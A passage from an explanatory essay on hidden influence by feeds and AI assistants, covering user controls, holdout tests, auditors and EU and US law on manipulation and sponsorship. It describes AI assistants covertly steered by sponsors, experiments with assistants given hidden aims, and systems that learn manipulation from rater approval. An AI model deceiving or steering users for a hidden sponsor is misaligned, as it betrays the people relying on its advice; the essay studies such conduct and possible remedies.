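The researchers then had some accounts start watching the unwanted topic again. The table shows the number of runs, out of five, in which the topic came back, meaning that the account got significantly more of it than a copy of the account that kept rejecting it.

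| How the account had rejected the topic | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the videos | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| "Not Interested" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Whether this is a fault depends on why someone starts watching again. Someone who has regained an interest in cooking wants the videos back, but someone trying to stop gambling may want TikTok to keep following her earlier request. A control could let users set how long the request lasts. Only 9% of the notices and controls that Guo and Wei catalogued stated how far their effects would reach or how long they would last.

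Meta's "See less" control for advertisements may be weaker. Castleman and Korolova asked a random half of participants to use it on either parenting or weight control, and found no significant reduction in advertisements on those topics. But the differences were in the right direction. The share of advertisements about parenting fell from 16.3% to 13.9% for people who used the control and rose from 13.0% to 19.1% for those who didn't. The study collected at most 22 advertisements per person, so it could easily have missed a useful effect. The researchers also sent many participants to the websites of advertisers on their topic, which probably led Meta to show them more advertisements about it.

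Newer controls let people name topics. On 10 December 2025, Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" in the United States for Reels, its short videos. It summarises users' main interests and lets them type in others, according to Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). Engadget's reporter was surprised by how quickly the feed seemed to adjust, but couldn't ask for fewer advertisements (*Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*). Bell's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026) reports that Instagram extended the feature to its main feed in June 2026, though not for people who want more posts from accounts they follow. Later that month, Hutchinson's *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (2026) reported that further tests still didn't address some of users' biggest requests.

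The summary of interests is useful because it shows the user what the system has inferred about her. But topic controls don't change the system's objective, so a reader who asks the bookshop for more sea novels may get the sea novels most likely to keep her on the site.

There are few figures on how many people use these controls. Meta's *User Control* lists many options, including a chronological feed and a 30-day break from suggested posts, but gives no usage rates. In the trial on X by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of participants used the chronological feed before the trial, though people who sign up for such a trial may not be typical. Polls are a poor substitute for usage data. In one publicised by the campaign group People v. Big Tech, 55% of respondents were not comfortable with behavioural profiling, but many of them may never have changed a setting.

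Turning personalisation off could give users a feed to compare with their usual one, but not if that feed is empty. According to EDRi, a European digital-rights group that has filed a complaint against YouTube, people who switch off YouTube's default recommendations get a blank screen and lose their watch history. On Facebook and Instagram, people had to choose the feed not based on profiling again each time they opened the app or website. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) reports that a court found this led to "choice fatigue".

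A user could also let another company rank her feed. The browser trials described earlier showed that outside software can do this on desktop computers, but people reported slightly worse experiences on average with the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Our reader would replace the bookshop's objective with someone else's, and the new ranking could only reorder the books the shop supplied.

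### Comparisons with what might have happened

The bookshop could show the titles it nearly recommended, with their prices and the publishers' descriptions. This would help users when an assistant talks down unsponsored books, as the persuasive assistant did in the book-shopping experiment. But the shop would still choose the alternatives, and it could place the harbour novel beside three worse books to make it look good.

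The first version of DISARM, by Smith and colleagues, had a side panel that included examples of what an assistant without the hidden aim might have said. People rarely used the panel, and such examples might have been more useful in the conversation itself.

Our reader could also ask a second assistant the same question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two honest assistants name the same novel 20% of the time, while an honest assistant and a steered one do so 5% of the time. Suppose also that she trusts the second assistant and gives the first a 50% chance of being honest. If they agree, the chance that the first is honest rises to 80%. If they disagree, it falls only to 46%, because even honest assistants usually name different novels. Comparing answers is more informative when honest assistants should agree, such as on which suitable flight is cheapest, and less informative if the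 same promotional web pages have influenced both assistants.

ChatGPT sometimes unintentionally gives users a second option to compare with its recommendation. *Ads inside AI*, a report by the maker of the ad blocker Adblock Plus, found in tests that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot match ads to the user's question rather than the answer, so the answer sometimes recommends a competitor of the advertised brand. This mismatch is encouraging, but a small number of test sessions can't establish that advertising never affects the answers.

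The bookshop could give more direct evidence by randomly withholding a recommendation from some readers, as in the holdout tests described earlier. Suppose 30% of readers shown the harbour novel choose it, compared with 24% of a random group not shown it.

24% / 30% = 80%

The recommendation therefore added a net six sales per 100 readers, and at most about four-fifths of the choices would have happened anyway. The share is lower if the recommendation also put some readers off, because it must then have persuaded more than six others to buy.

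These figures would tell our reader how strongly the recommendation moves people, but not whether it moves them towards something they value. The shop could add what happened afterwards, again with invented numbers:

| Per 100 readers | Shown the novel | Not shown it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose it | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Finish it | 18 | 17 | 1 |

Here the recommendation led to six more sales but only one more finished book. If it had led to five more finished books, our reader would have much better reason to follow it.

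The shop would need a lot of data to publish such figures. With 1,000 readers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the six-point difference in sales would run from about 2 to 10 points. Distinguishing the one-point difference in finished books from zero would require more than 11,000 readers per group. The shop could therefore publish these figures only for titles it recommends often, or for its recommendations as a whole. Publishing them might also change what readers choose, as visible download counts did in the Music Lab experiment.

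The comparison also misses long-term changes in taste, because the readers who weren't shown the harbour novel have still used the shop for years. Suppose 24% of them chose it, but only 10% would have if the shop had never promoted sea novels. The display would then count the other 14% as people who wanted the book anyway. Only a holdout that began when readers joined could detect this.

### Competition and auditors

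The bookshop would produce all these figures itself, and a shop willing to hide a sponsorship might also publish a misleading comparison. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt has argued that the usual remedies of privacy and user control will not work, and has proposed outside auditors for recommender systems.

On privacy, he argues that recommendations would be mostly useless without personal data, as anyone can see by opening YouTube in a private browser window. Most people won't accept a much worse product to protect their data. On control, he argues that few people customise anything, even when they can. Users who do customise still depend on information from other people. A system can't predict that someone who liked *Firefly* and *Star Trek* will like *Star Wars* without other people's ratings or reviews. By the time she makes a choice, the system has already ruled out most of the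 options.

The TikTok experiment suggests that controls can be more effective than this implies, because the button worked for accounts that kept using it. But most people won't use it so persistently. A tool that people install once may do better. Adblock Plus reports that its two blockers hid about 25 million advertisements on ChatGPT between 30 April and 17 August 2026. Those advertisements appeared in separate, labelled boxes. Ines Zelch, a researcher quoted in the report, expects advertising within answers to require a new kind of blocker. Her team's software detects such advertising well, but the team has been able to test the software only on artificially generated data.

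Steinhardt's first proposal is competition. If many companies could offer their own versions of the Facebook feed, Facebook would have to make one that people preferred. He acknowledges this would probably require forcing platforms to share data or work with one another's services. Competition also does little about harms that people can't see, and he suggests that a feed's effects could be like lead poisoning, which people take a long time to notice.

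Steinhardt therefore also suggests auditors to examine these systems and report bad effects to users. Advertisers already buy a similar service from firms such as DoubleVerify, which check whether advertisements appear in suitable places. He expects users to want audits too, but doubts that most of them could understand the results or tell which auditors to trust. Counterauditors could expose bad auditors, but he isn't sure that anyone can design incentives that reliably lead to the truth.

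Honest auditors also face practical problems. To copy accounts, Kaplan and colleagues had to work out how TikTok's app reports what people watch, then imitate those reports and sign them with the app's security code. TikTok could probably stop this with an update. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits are hard to reproduce and their findings soon go out of date, so a rating a user reads today might describe a system that no longer exists. In KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, the same researchers call for continuous audits that use the same methods on several platforms, with automated accounts that behave more like real people.

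### Should users have to judge at all?

All these options take users' time. Checking 50 recommendations a day for 30 seconds each would take 25 minutes. One view is that interfaces should give people the information and let them decide. Another is that people already have too much to check and need systems that serve them well by default. Steinhardt gives the example of clean drinking water, which governments in rich countries provide without asking each person to choose it.

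Experiments by Röttger and colleagues provide some evidence for the second view. Changing the software made AI-written opinions less distorted, but warning the writers had no reliable effect.

However, someone has to decide what serving users well means and check that a system does it. Clicks and satisfaction ratings are not enough, because a system can raise both by steering people. A company that says its system is on the user's side but publishes no evidence is asking for the same trust as the bookshop with the hidden sponsor. Better-aligned systems therefore still need holdout tests and published objectives, but researchers and auditors can examine these on everyone's behalf.

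The interface could then focus on the few things users can apply immediately, such as who paid for a recommendation, what the main alternative costs, and how to reject a topic permanently. Users would still depend on auditors they can't easily judge, but other researchers could repeat an audit and publish any conflicting results.

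## What does the law require, and can it reach influence nobody notices?

Auditors can test a system from outside, but they need the company's permission or a legal right to see its payments, instructions and internal experiments. The European Union and the United States both prohibit misleading consumers, but neither prohibits hidden influence in general. The rules against misleading consumers apply fairly well to an assistant that conceals a sponsor. They are much harder to apply to a feed that changes people's tastes over a year, because the feed may involve no false statements and its users may not regret the result.

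### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- It uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
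- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets each condition. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

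The Commission reads the condition about techniques broadly. It calls a technique subliminal if people remain unaware of the influence, of how it works or of its effects. The usual example is an image that flashes past too quickly to notice, but the Commission also lists drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. An assistant that praises a sponsored book and passes over the rest does something similar. The ban also covers influence that people recognise but can't resist, so Marianne's suspicion of her feed would not exempt it from the Act.

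The Commission counts a system as "purposefully manipulative" even if it learned to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation earned approval from human raters. It therefore agrees with the philosophers who think manipulation doesn't require human intention. But it exempts incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions.

The Commission takes its test for distorted behaviour from consumer law. Regulators must show that the technique is likely to change the decisions of an average member of the group, but they don't have to prove that it changed anyone's. A minor influence is not enough to meet the test. When a system tailors its influence so closely to individuals that the average means little, regulators can consider the effect on a particular person instead.

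Most hidden influence escapes the ban because it doesn't meet the last condition, significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe, lasting and widespread it is and how vulnerable the victims are. But the European Commission adds that the effect on each individual must be material and significant. Suppose the bookshop's assistant leads a million readers to waste €3 each. The shop gains €3 million, but no reader loses an amount that a regulator would call significant. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured outcomes below the Act's threshold, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

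The Act can cover gradual harm. Its Recital 29, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers to harms "that may be accumulated over time". That would help against a companion app that slowly makes a lonely person dependent on it. It would help our reader less, because moving from sea novels to crime novels isn't obviously a harm, however long it takes. In one of the Commission's examples, a music service infers users' emotions and picks songs to match. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely as long as the service avoids playing too many depressing songs.

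The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold for prohibition is high and partly very subjective. The Commission wants regulators to read the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are large. It also accepts that advertising is not manipulative in itself.

### The duty to identify an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a line in the terms and conditions is not sufficient notice, and neither is a vague reference to an "assistant".

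This duty doesn't cover recommender systems, because they don't hold a conversation. The bookshop's assistant must give the notice, but the notice doesn't have to mention the publisher's payment. The duty's stated purpose is to help people decide how far to trust what an AI tells them, yet in the experiments described earlier, identity labels had no measurable effect on persuasion.

Under the guidelines, an AI agent, which carries out tasks such as bookings and purchases, should also disclose the person it acts for. An advertiser's agent that negotiates with a customer would therefore have to name the advertiser. The bookshop's assistant, if it counts as an agent, could name the shop and still leave out the publisher. The European Commission also stresses that a system can satisfy Article 50 and still be unlawful for other reasons.

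The EU has amended its AI Act since adopting it. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), an amending law called the AI Omnibus gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market. Breaches can cost €15 million or 3% of turnover. *Chapter II*, an independent guide to the Act, now lists ten prohibited practices, up from eight in the original text.

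### Rules for platforms and political advertisers

The Digital Services Act, or DSA, covers online platforms, which publish material supplied by their users. They include social networks and marketplaces, though probably not a bookshop that sells only its own stock. Four of its articles bear directly on hidden influence:

- Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair free and informed decisions.
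- Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more than others.
- Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling.
- Article 40 gives approved researchers access to very large platforms' data for studying risks to society.

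Article 25 doesn't require significant harm, but it doesn't apply where EU consumer or data-protection law already does. Those laws have their own rules against manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Europe's data-protection authorities treat dark patterns as a breach of the duty to process personal data fairly. Article 27 requires an explanation in words, so a platform can comply without publishing the numerical weights in its formula.

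The Commission issued its first DSA fine on 5 December 2025, fining X €120 million. It found that X's blue check marks misled users about which accounts X had verified, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. All three concern things an investigator can see, and none required proof that X had changed anyone's opinion.

More recent cases concern the design of feeds. On 6 February 2026, the Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok's design breaches the DSA. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports the Commission's view that endless scrolling can put users into "autopilot mode". A fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion in revenue that ByteDance reportedly hoped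 for in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

The Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram on 10 July, according to NL Times' *“Addictive design”* (2026). MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendation algorithms, autoplay and notifications among the features the Commission criticised. On 6 November, the EU told TikTok to change its "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", Euronews reported in *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

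The addictive-design cases rely on a different part of the DSA, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks". This may be the most promising rule for a feed that shifts taste, because regulators can use evidence about millions of people and don't have to identify a particular person whom the feed changed. But the risk must be of a kind the DSA recognises, such as a threat to public health, minors or civic debate. The rule could therefore cover a feed that led users towards political activists, as X's did in the trial by Gauthier and colleagues, but not one that led them towards crime fiction.

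Political advertising has stricter rules. Regulation 2024/900, which has applied since October 2025, requires a label and the sponsor's name on each political advertisement. If the advertiser used personal data to choose who sees it, recipients must also be told the main parameters and logic of the targeting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but propose it as a better model for chatbots than a label that says only "AI".

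The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. In its 2026 work programme, it scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act is unlikely to bind companies soon.

### Deception law in the United States

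The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone.

In 2015 the agency added that an advertisement can be deceptive because it doesn't look like one, even if everything in it is true. Its endorsement guides also call for clear disclosure of any payment that might affect how people judge a recommendation. These principles fit an assistant that promotes a product by choosing which true facts to mention.

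The FTC has already brought a case over alleged paid placement in a ranked table, and much the same legal argument would apply to a sponsored chatbot. LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, described its information as objective. The FTC alleged that companies could pay for better ratings and higher positions, and in 2020 LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000.

The FTC's largest dark-pattern cases involved people who could see that they had lost money. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million over a confusing button layout that led players to buy things by accident. According to the FTC, more than a million users had complained. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. The FTC's evidence included internal messages,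 and in one an employee called the business of driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world".

States have begun to regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the companion is an AI and that they should take a break. An early draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that restriction. The final law therefore focuses more on disclosing that the companion is an AI than on how it keeps people engaged. It also excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it probably doesn't cover the bookshop's bot.

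### The sponsored assistant and the year-long feed

The table shows how these rules apply to two cases. In one, a shop's AI assistant quietly favours a publisher that pays. In the other, a large platform's feed shifts users' tastes over a year because the shift brings them back more often.

| | Assistant with a hidden sponsor | Feed that shifts taste |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation ban | Unlikely, unless the harm is significant | Unlikely, unless the harm is significant |
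| AI Act, AI notice | Must identify the AI but not the sponsor | Doesn't apply |
| EU consumer law | Probably unlawful | Only if something misleads users |
| DSA | Depends on whether the service is a platform | Must explain ranking and reduce systemic risks |
| FTC deception standard | Probably unlawful | Only if something misleads users |
| California's SB 243 | Probably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

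EU consumer law deals with the assistant most directly. It blacklists some practices as always unfair, including showing search results without disclosing payment for a higher position. A regulator using the blacklist must prove the payment and the missing disclosure, but not that consumers were harmed or decided differently. The shop might reply that one conversational answer is not a search result, or that the rule was never meant for a shop searching its own shelves. If that argument succeeded, the shop would still face the more general rule against hiding commercial intent, which applies only if the omission is likely to affect a purchase.

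Consumer law and the FTC's deception standard apply little to the feed if the platform made no false promise. A platform that advertised its feed as "what you love" while selecting posts that change what people love might be making a misleading claim, but most companies would call the phrase harmless exaggeration. An American regulator could instead argue that the feed is unfair, which requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, unlike the European Commission in its reading of the AI Act. But the FTC would still have to show that the change in people's tastes is an injury.

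### Who could prove it?

Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a regulator, and regulators can also start a case themselves. But few people complain about influence they haven't noticed. Epic's million complaints came from people who had seen a charge on a bill, whereas the bookshop's customer enjoyed her novel and has nothing similar to prompt a complaint.

Even a customer who learned of the sponsorship might be unable to prove that it changed her choice. In many courts, someone who sues for damages must show that this is more likely than not. In the book-shopping experiment, 26.8% of people with the neutral assistant chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% with the persuasive assistant and 40.7% with the subtle one. If persuasion put nobody off the sponsored books, the chance that it caused a particular buyer's choice was:

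persuasive: (61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2 ≈ 56%

subtle: (40.7 − 26.8) / 40.7 ≈ 34%

On these figures, a typical customer of the persuasive assistant could just about win her case, while a customer of the subtle one would lose, even though the subtle assistant would have changed about 139 choices among a thousand customers. A rule that requires each victim to prove causation therefore favours companies that influence people gently, whose customers also notice least.

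A regulator can avoid this problem by proving what a company did rather than how it affected a particular person. To show that a publisher paid and that the assistant concealed it, a regulator needs the contract and the hidden instruction, both of which are written down. A civil-society group took a similar approach against Meta in Amsterdam. It had to show how the menus in Facebook and Instagram worked, but not that the feed had affected anyone. In October 2025 the court ordered Meta to let users of both apps keep their choice of a feed without profiling.

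The feed is harder to investigate because the important evidence may not exist. Under Article 40, researchers with access can request individual histories of what people saw, and the Commission's rules for that access also mention the results of A/B tests. Those records could show that people who received certain posts in March wanted more of them by December. But without a year-long holdout test, a platform can answer that users' tastes changed on their own and the feed adapted to them. Researchers can use Article 40 to see the results of such a test, but not to make a platform run one. The data are also available only for research on systemic risks in the EU, so an American lawyer couldn't use Article 40 to get evidence for a client.

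The European Commission says that a system's opacity may affect whether regulators accept a causal link between its techniques and the harm, but doesn't say whether it would make them more or less likely to accept one. If regulators inferred a link when a company could have kept records and didn't, companies would have a reason to keep them. But companies would be better off knowing as little as possible about their systems' effects if regulators treated the link as unproven.

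American regulators can also demand information before anyone complains. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test the chatbots and make money from engagement. Whether an agency issues such orders depends on its priorities and staff, and it learns only what the companies have recorded.

### Disclosure, prohibition or loyalty?

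One argument for disclosure duties is that they restrict users' freedom less than a ban would, but disclosure may help regulators more than users. Once a shop has to state who pays for its recommendations, a regulator can check the statement against the shop's accounts. Lying then becomes an offence that can be proved without showing any psychological effect on users. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of intent to be binding and auditable because a company may misreport what its chatbot is meant to do.

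Disclosure also has weaknesses that enforcement can't fix. People overlook labels, labels leave much of the influence in place, and advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may push harder. If a feed has learned from millions of clicks how to shift users' tastes, its owner may be unable to state any purpose for it beyond "engagement". A disclosure duty can also lead companies to stop the activity altogether. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU before Regulation 2024/900 took effect, and both said its requirements were unworkable. Small campaigns lost a cheap way to reach voters as a result.

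A ban protects even people who never read a notice, but it is hard to define. A broad rule against influence that users don't understand would prohibit almost every recommendation, while the AI Act's narrower rule leaves out most commercial steering. In the United States, a ban on certain rankings would also face a free-speech challenge. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's choices about which posts to display can be protected expression, but it did not decide whether that covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

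Bans work better when they target a payment instead of a state of mind. EU financial law already prohibits investment advisers who call their advice independent from keeping commissions from the companies whose products they recommend. Legislators could apply the same rule to AI assistants that present themselves as impartial. Other assistants could still use commissions to fund a free service for people who would rather have slightly biased advice than pay for a subscription.

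The most ambitious proposal is a duty of loyalty. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies resemble doctors and lawyers, because people have to trust them with personal information and can't easily check what they do with it. The law requires doctors and lawyers to act in their patients' and clients' interests, and a duty of loyalty would require the same of these companies. A company couldn't let its assistant favour a publisher at the reader's expense, even with a label, or use its feed to cultivate a taste merely because it was profitable.

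Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors of such companies already owe duties to shareholders, whose profits may depend on this behaviour. Doctors face less of this conflict because they don't usually earn more when patients spend longer in the waiting room. A statute could put users' interests first, but courts would then have to decide what those interests are. That is manageable when a customer asks for the cheapest suitable flight, but much harder when a feed has helped form the preferences she judges it by, because the platform could defend almost any ranking by pointing out that she now likes it.

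The duty of loyalty offers one answer to the problem of proof. When a trustee has a personal interest in a deal, courts often require him to show that it was fair, instead of requiring the beneficiary to show that it wasn't. A similar rule could require a company that has a sponsor, or that profits when people use its feed for longer, to produce the results of long-term holdout tests. A small bookshop might never have enough customers for such a test, so an honest shop could be found at fault for lacking data unless legislators exempted it or accepted weaker evidence.
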